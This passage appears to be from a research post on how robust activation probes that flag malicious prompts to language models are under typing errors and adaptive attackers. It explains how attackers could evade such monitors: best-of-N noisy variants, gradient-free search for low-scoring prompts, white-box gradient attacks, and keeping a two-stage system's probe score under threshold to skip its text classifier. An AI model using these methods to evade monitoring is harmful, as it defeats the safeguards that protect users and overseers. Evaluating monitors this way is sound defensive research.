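The last-token probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4% under localised errors. Replacing its linear classifier with an MLP didn't help, and that version lost 12.5 points. The three probes that read the full message each lost at most 0.5 points.

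The choice of pooling rule mattered more when the errors were spread out. The mean-pooled MLP probe did worst, presumably because it gives damaged and undamaged tokens equal weight. Attention and MultiMax probes can rely on the tokens that still carry a clear signal. The difference between those two is far too small to matter, given how much the results varied between repetitions.

David and colleagues also found a fix for last-token probes that takes little extra compute. The defender adds about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message, reads the activation at the end of that text, and removes the text before the model answers. The effect of the errors has mostly faded by the end of the added text, and the fix cut the loss under localised errors from 12 points to 0.6. Training the last-token probe on prompts with errors only cut the loss to 3.7 points.

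Changing the dataset hurt detection much more than typing errors did. When the researchers left whole datasets out of training and tested on those, the last-token probe caught only 39% of malicious prompts at 1% FPR, even on prompts without typing errors. This figure comes from the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts.

### Why noise is a weaker test than an adversary

Typing errors change activations, but they aren't aimed at the probe. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically changes a linear probe's score only 1/64 (1/√4096) as much as a shift of the same length aimed directly against the probe. The actual ratio will differ, because real typing errors don't produce random shifts and an attacker who types text can't aim perfectly. Even so, an attacker looks for the changes that noise is unlikely to produce.

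An attacker can also try many noisy versions of a prompt and keep the best one. Localised errors hid about 12% of the malicious prompts that the last-token probe would otherwise have caught. If an attacker tried 20 sets of errors on one prompt, each with an independent 12% chance of success, at least one would evade the probe 92% of the time (1 − 0.88^20). Real attempts are not independent, because some prompts are much closer to the threshold than others. Even so, an average over random errors can make a probe look much safer than it is against such an attacker.

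*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) shows how much this kind of selection can matter. On Llama, a probe that reads the start of the model's answer caught every attack that used either of two fixed evasion methods. When the attacker instead generated just 21 variants, without using gradients, and kept the one with the lowest probe score, the probe caught only 65% of attacks.

Typing errors also aren't chosen to evade the probe, and they may make the answer worse. With the spread-out errors, a language-model judge rated 50% to 76% of answers equivalent to the originals, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The errors sometimes made models comply with malicious requests they had previously refused. This happened for 20% of such requests on Llama. An attacker could look for errors that have this effect and also lower the probe's score.

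### What carries over to an attacker with gradients

An attacker with full access can do everything a customer can do, so a successful attack without gradients is also evidence against white-box robustness. The attention probe that GPT-5 fooled with ordinary prose can't be safe from someone who can compute its gradients. If a probe misses 2.4% of known jailbreaks, a white-box attacker can start with those and search for more.

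A monitor that passes these tests can still fail against a white-box attack. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes one that looked robust because a suffix that had defeated another monitor moved its score by only 0.10, compared with 2.2 for the other monitor. The suffix was 13 tokens long and followed an answer of about 1,000 tokens, so it had little influence on the final activation. An adaptive white-box attack on the same monitor then succeeded.

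Rankings of pooling rules may not carry over to gradient attacks either. Attention and MultiMax were equally robust to random typing errors, but such errors are unlikely to produce the one odd token that can dominate an attention probe's weighting, whereas a gradient search would look for it. In the Gemini study, rolling attention did better than MultiMax mainly because it raised fewer false alarms on long prompts, which has little to do with how hard either is to fool.

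In Anthropic's two-stage design, the text classifier runs only if the probe's score passes the first threshold, so an attacker who knows the probe and can keep its score below that threshold never has to fool the classifier. The threshold is low enough to flag 5.5% of ordinary traffic, which means the attacker has to make the activations look quite harmless. However, the embedding attacks of Bailey and colleagues pushed scores down to that level on much simpler probes. Running the text classifier on a random sample of the remaining traffic would catch some of these attacks but would require more compute.

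No published study appears to have used gradients to attack the input of a rolling attention probe or of Anthropic's all-layer probe. Outsiders can't do this on Gemini or Claude, but they could on an open model. David and colleagues have trained attention and MultiMax probes on Llama-3.1-8B with public data and published their code. Another group could therefore attack those probes with typed text, first using only the probes' scores and then their gradients, and measure how much of the advantage over mean pooling remains.
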